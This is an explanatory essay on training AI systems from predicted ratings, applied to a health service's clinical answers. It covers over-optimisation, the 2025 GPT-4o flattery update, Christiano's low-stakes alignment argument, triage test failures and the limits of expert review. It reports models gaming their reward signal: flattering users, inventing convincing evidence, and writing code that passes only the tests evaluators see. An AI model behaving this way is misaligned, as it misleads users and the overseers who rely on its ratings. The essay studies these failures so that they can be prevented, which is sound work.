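| Qwen3-8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
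| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Compared with training directly on the expert, Qwen recovered the full gain with a third of the samples and about 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. Haiku recovered the full gain with a tenth. But even the smallest runs needed thousands of critiques. The health service can buy about 430 explained ratings a month, so collecting the first 3,000 would take seven months. It couldn't safely start with fewer, because fine-tuning Qwen's predictor on a small number of samples reduced its agreement with the expert.

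### What the feedback should contain

Written critiques seem to matter a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained a Qwen predictor on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest run, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. When they used the critiques without the scores, the predictor did as well as one that learned from both, and the system recovered about 80% of the gain.

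The scores-only predictor also produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, so some of their robustness may come from writing the critique first. The expert's critiques were long and written just before the score. A clinician's two-line explanation may contain much less information.

Ye and Benton found that choosing which outputs to send to the expert gave no better a predictor than picking them at random. They tried choosing the outputs on which repeated predictions varied most, and those on which the predictor and the expert disagreed most. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did. But Ye and Benton tested selection only for prompts, which can use just five or ten examples. Selection might still help when fine-tuning on thousands.

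The prompt-based runs used most of their expert scores for measurement. Each rubric used ten critiques, but comparing the rubrics took 800 or more expert scores, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation between predictor and expert precisely takes about 1,000 samples. If the true correlation is 0.3, even 100 independent samples give a standard error of 0.09, which is nearly as large as the typical difference between rubrics of about 0.1.

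These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs for each method. Runs with the same data could differ noticeably. The experts were also language models, and their repeated scores for the same output varied by 4 or 5 points. Human experts disagree with one another in more complicated ways, and a system might learn to persuade them.

### Why a positive correlation helps at first

A simple calculation explains why even a mediocre predictor can improve a system early on. For one question, let π(y) be the chance that the system gives answer y, P(y) its predicted rating and Q(y) its expert rating. A small training step makes answers with above-average predictions more likely:

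change in π(y) = η × π(y) × (P(y) − average P)

Here η is the size of the step. The change in the average expert rating is the sum of each answer's change in probability multiplied by its expert rating:

change in average Q = η × sum over answers of π(y) × (P(y) − average P) × Q(y) = η × Cov(P, Q)

The covariance has the same sign as the correlation, so if the correlation is positive, the average expert rating rises. In the example with four answers, the covariance starts at 0.875, and a step of size 0.1 raises the clinicians' average rating from 3.25 to about 3.34.

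But the covariance depends on which answers the system currently gives. By the middle stage in the table, it has fallen to about zero, which is why the clinicians' average peaks there. After that, among the answers the system still gives often, those with higher predicted ratings are worse. The service can't detect this from a correlation measured before training, so it has to measure the correlation again on new outputs.

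The calculation also assumes that training changes the probability of each answer separately. But in a neural network, making one answer more likely affects many others, including some that nobody has rated. Ye and Benton compared the calculation with real training and found that it usually predicted improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent, invented or overlong text, can lower scores much faster than ordinary improvements raise them.

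When predicted ratings have almost no correlation with correctness from the start, training on them may not improve accuracy even early on. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose predicted reward had almost no correlation with correctness during training. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. By the end, its accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and its answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

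### Repeated rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated how much fresh ratings should help if α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new predictor for each, would add β × d × log k to the true rating. Going from one round to three would therefore help as much as going from three to nine.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining the predictor. They used small models, and a larger reward model supplied the comparisons in place of people. Each round added new comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation shrank but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training the predictor on all the comparisons collected worked better than using only the latest ones.

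They also compared ways to start each round, and going back to the original system was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest version sometimes failed badly, because an over-optimised system was hard to repair even with a better predictor. Ye and Benton found something similar for Qwen. Training again from the original system recovered the full gain with the second- and third-round predictors, but not with the first-round predictor, which had learned only from the untrained system's outputs.

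Collecting all the new ratings on outputs from the system being trained is risky. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows mathematically that a system's outputs influence the next update of its rating predictor, and that ordinary training ignores this effect. The system can then produce poor outputs with high predicted ratings, and retraining the predictor on them can reinforce its errors. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the predictor was too simple to represent true quality.

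Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training. The service can also take two simpler precautions, keeping all its old ratings in the training data and restarting from the original system each round. Results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that these help, at least for a few rounds.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

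Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users who got the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

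OpenAI weighed positive numbers against a few people's impressions and relied on the numbers when it decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

The user trial was a weak check on this mistake because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been added to the training. Only the experts applied a different standard. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial.

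It is hard to know how much weight OpenAI should have given its testers' doubts at the time, because the company doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Blocking every release that feels slightly off to someone would also delay good updates. Before deciding whether to release this one, OpenAI could have asked the testers to describe what bothered them, then had experts compare the old and new models' answers to a few hundred random conversations with that concern in mind. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good, and that it will test for flattery before launch.

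### When to collect ratings and when to stop

The service shouldn't rely on training statistics to decide when to stop a run. *EvalStop* (2026) found that stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of over-optimised runs and interrupted 25% of healthy ones. When it used an outside evaluation instead, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised.

With 600 expert ratings for one round of training, the service could proceed as follows:

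1. Have clinicians rate four drafts for each of 50 questions, with short written reasons. If the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for drafts of the same question isn't clearly above zero, improve the predictor before training.
2. Train in short stretches and save a copy of the system after each. Track the length of answers, the refusal rate and the number of specific claims, which cost nothing to count. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to check early.
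3. After each stretch, have clinicians rate two new answers to each of the same 50 questions. The budget allows two such checks.
4. Continue only while the clinicians' average rises. If the predicted average rises and theirs doesn't, stop and go back to the last good copy.
5. Before release, have clinicians rate the old and new systems' answers to 100 new questions, without knowing which is which. Ask them whether anything seems wrong that the rubric doesn't cover, and investigate their concerns before launching.

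The ratings in step 1 also measure how good the original system's answers to those 50 questions were. If half the variation in ratings comes from differences between questions, each check in step 3 measures the change since step 1 with a standard error of about 0.09 points. A check would usually detect a fall of 0.3 points but often miss one of 0.1. The final test needs new questions because the service will have picked the copy that did best on the old ones, and that copy will have done best partly by luck.

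If the final test shows a clear improvement, the service can release the new system and audit it as usual. To start another round, it should add all the new ratings and reasons to the old ones, retrain the predictor and begin again from the original system. Once a round produces no improvement larger than the margin of error, another round with the same budget is unlikely to be worth the clinicians' time.

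## When a good average rating is enough

The managers learn mostly about averages from all 600 of the health service's ratings. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage one bad answer can do.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which averages are enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources quickly, because either would prevent people from correcting it.

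Christiano wanted to split the problem of making AI systems do what people want into two parts, low-stakes situations and catastrophes, and to work on the easier low-stakes part first. He didn't claim that most uses of AI are low-stakes.

### The argument and its bound

The argument for relying on averages has four steps:

1. People evaluate decisions that the system actually makes, so nobody has to think of the difficult cases in advance.
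2. Developers keep retraining the system on these evaluations.
3. When the inputs change, the system does worse for a while, then adapts as the new cases enter its training data.
4. No single decision does much damage, so these bad periods cost little in total.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do if the system behaves well ever after. Let *k* be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and let *T* be the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an equally capable system that does what people want, within the order of:

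ρ × *k* × √*T*

To see where this comes from, we can start with a history in which every decision is good and replace each decision in turn with the one the system actually made. Each replacement loses the difference in value between the two decisions, and these losses add up to the total loss. When *k* is 1, learning theorists call this sum *regret*. They have proved that, for some kinds of model, regret grows only as fast as √*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

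Dividing the bound by *T* gives a bound of ρ*k*/√*T* on the average loss per decision. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, a delay of 10 decisions limits the average loss to 0.01 of the maximum damage a decision can do. With a delay of 10,000, the limit is 10 times the maximum, which is useless because no decision can do more than the maximum.

The system may still do well when the bound is uninformative. If the √*T* result holds, having *k* copies of the system take turns also gives a tighter bound. Each copy gets its feedback before its next decision, and the total loss is of order ρ√(*kT*). With a delay of 10,000, that is 0.1 of the maximum per decision. With either bound, a shorter delay gives a better guarantee.

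The delay is measured in decisions rather than days, so it can be long even when people react fast. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, but a service that handles billions of messages a week sends hundreds of millions in that time.

Sparse ratings weaken the guarantee further. It still holds if the rated answers are chosen at random, because the argument requires only an unbiased estimate of each decision's value. But if clinicians rate 0.3% of the answers, the system learns from 0.3% as many examples, which makes the bound about 18 times as large (1/√0.003).

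The √*T* result holds for *convex* losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano only conjectures that a similar bound holds for them. He reasons that if training fails to find the best network, this limits well-behaved and badly behaved systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He thought the experiments known in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view.

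### One answer can do lasting harm

The low-stakes argument gives *average-case assurance*, which is confidence that a system does well overall. A good average provides very little *worst-case assurance*, which is confidence that the system never, or almost never, does anything worse than some limit.

Suppose 20 of the month's 200,000 answers tell someone having a heart attack to wait until morning. Even if each deserves a 1 instead of a 5, together they lower the average rating by only 0.0004 points, a two-hundredth of the audit's margin of error. Retraining the system next month won't help those 20 people. Finding no dangerous answers in a sample of 600 wouldn't rule them out either, because there could still be up to about 1,000 a month.

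A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, shows that a tool can do well on average and poorly on severe cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 60 medical cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. The tool's advice on urgency was acceptable for 80% of the 60 cases in their basic version. But in 33 of 64 answers to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it described early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

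The 52% failure rate is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 64 answers came from only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. They tested six other models on the basic versions of those cases. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, which demanded a single letter and banned questions, and 50% of the time when they could reply in prose to a message written as a patient would write it. But in every failed prose reply, the model advised same-day care, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now".

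The test is therefore better evidence that there is a weakness with some emergencies than of how common that weakness is, but no one could have detected the weakness from the 80% figure.

Christiano's argument excludes irreversible harm by definition, so none of this refutes it. But a developer can't apply the argument to chest pain just because it works for cold remedies.

### Ratings can reward what looks right

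The argument also assumes that people can measure how good each decision was. In the forecasting tournament, raters gave explanations credit for length, which had almost no relation to accuracy. Training on such ratings would produce longer explanations and could produce errors that are harder to spot.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a system on predicted human ratings. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on ratings from two predictors, one built from people's verdicts on such arguments and one from general chatbot votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest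 tests, which were much like the tests people write when they check code.

People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, some from before training and some from after, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts.

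| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the systems more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In the top row, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than chance. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

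Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the predictors never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward didn't depend on whether it did. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training on the chatbot-vote predictor raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

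The original team defended the design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of this critique. They argued that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the predictor imitates raters who don't have time to check a long text.

That reply is partly convincing, since a clinician with five minutes can't check everything either. But few developers would knowingly train a system on questions it can't answer. The human results still show that a system can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its training signal contains little information about the truth, though they don't show that ordinary training on human approval usually has this effect.

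*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements on a marketplace test.

### Experts, extra time and AI help

The health service pays clinicians, who know more about medicine than Wen's readers knew about their passages. This expertise helps, but experts still miss a lot when an AI system has already given an answer.

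- **Patient messages.** Primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to a summary by the PcMED Project.
- **Mammograms.** *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.
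- **Teaching videos.** In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's output, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct output. They revised their own ratings about as rarely when the judge was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

A good record may make this worse. The first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct, to establish trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human ones, more persuasive. A system with an excellent average could therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch its rare bad answers.

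There is less evidence on extra time. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) suggests that experts overlooked a problem with citations partly because checking references is slow, and partly because they didn't know that language models invent them. More time would fix only the first cause.

Some forms of AI help improve accuracy and others reduce it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and single raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

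The researchers then showed raters different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. Seeing its search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right, and didn't hurt accuracy where it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further where it was right, but significantly lowered accuracy where it was wrong. When raters saw all of this, they were no more accurate overall than with no help.

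Raters from the same pool later reached 82.7% accuracy without help, and seeing the evidence no longer improved it. Showing them everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy.

Another kind of help is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on non-experts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single AI adviser made no significant difference. With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

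These methods may also help least with the strongest systems, where people most need them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Damage in small pieces

Christiano concedes that even if safeguards forced every large change to happen slowly, a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

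A milder version could happen at the health service. Suppose its answers gradually make patients a little too confident about managing long-term illnesses alone. A clinician might reasonably give each answer a 4, and the monthly average would stay the same while more patients missed check-ups. Rating more answers wouldn't reveal the trend, because the harm is barely visible in any one of them.

In Christiano's bound, the value of a decision includes its later effects, so a perfect measure of value would cover this damage, but ratings of single answers don't. The service could look for slow harm by giving a random group of users an older version for six months and comparing how often they and the other users attend check-ups. That would detect lower attendance, but not harm that nobody thought to measure.

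### Deciding whether an average is enough

Before relying on an average, the managers can ask, for each use of the system, how bad one failure could be, how soon anyone would notice it, whether people could undo it, and whether experts can recognise it when they see it. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Use | Worst likely failure | Time to notice | Can be undone | Experts can recognise it | Average enough? |
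|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking hobby videos | A dull evening | Days | Yes | Yes, the viewers can | Yes |
| Advice on cold remedies | A wasted trip to the pharmacy | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on chest pain | Death | Perhaps never | No | Usually | No |
| Advice on managing diabetes for years | Slow damage to health | Years | Partly | Not from one answer | No |

The service can't simply apply this to its typical answer, because a question about a cold may mention chest pain halfway through. It has to decide which answers belong to a dangerous group and, as with any detector, also sample the answers it leaves out of that group.

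**If one failure can be severe**, the service needs targeted tests as well as the average. Clinicians can write cases for each known danger, including the less obvious presentations that ChatGPT Health handled badly, and count the failures separately. The tests should use messages like the ones patients send, allow follow-up questions, and try more than one format, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that format alone can change the result. Passing these tests is good evidence that the service handles the dangers the clinicians thought of, but weak evidence that it handles others.

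An ordinary audit can also record how serious each error is. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written visit notes. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected, so a wrong dose counted more than a misspelling.

If failures take a long time to notice, the service can release each new version to 1% of users first and have clinicians rate its answers daily. This reduces the delay and the number of people harmed before a failure is noticed.

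**If a bad answer could cause permanent harm**, a clinician should review it before the patient gets it. If 1% of the month's answers, or 2,000, concern possible emergencies, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about one full-time clinician. A patient with chest pain can't wait for that review, so the service should immediately send a fixed message telling them to call an ambulance.

Review works better for some errors than others. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot. If the service's reviewers missed two-thirds of bad answers, as the physicians did with patient messages, about 13 of 20 dangerous answers would get past them. The service can test its reviewers with planted errors. It can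 also ask them to write down how urgent the case is before they see the system's answer, which makes them less likely to just accept it.

**If experts can't recognise the failure**, they won't reliably catch it through ratings or review. The service can test the system on past cases with known outcomes, and track what happens to patients who use it. If it can do neither and the harm could be serious, it should refer the patient to a doctor.
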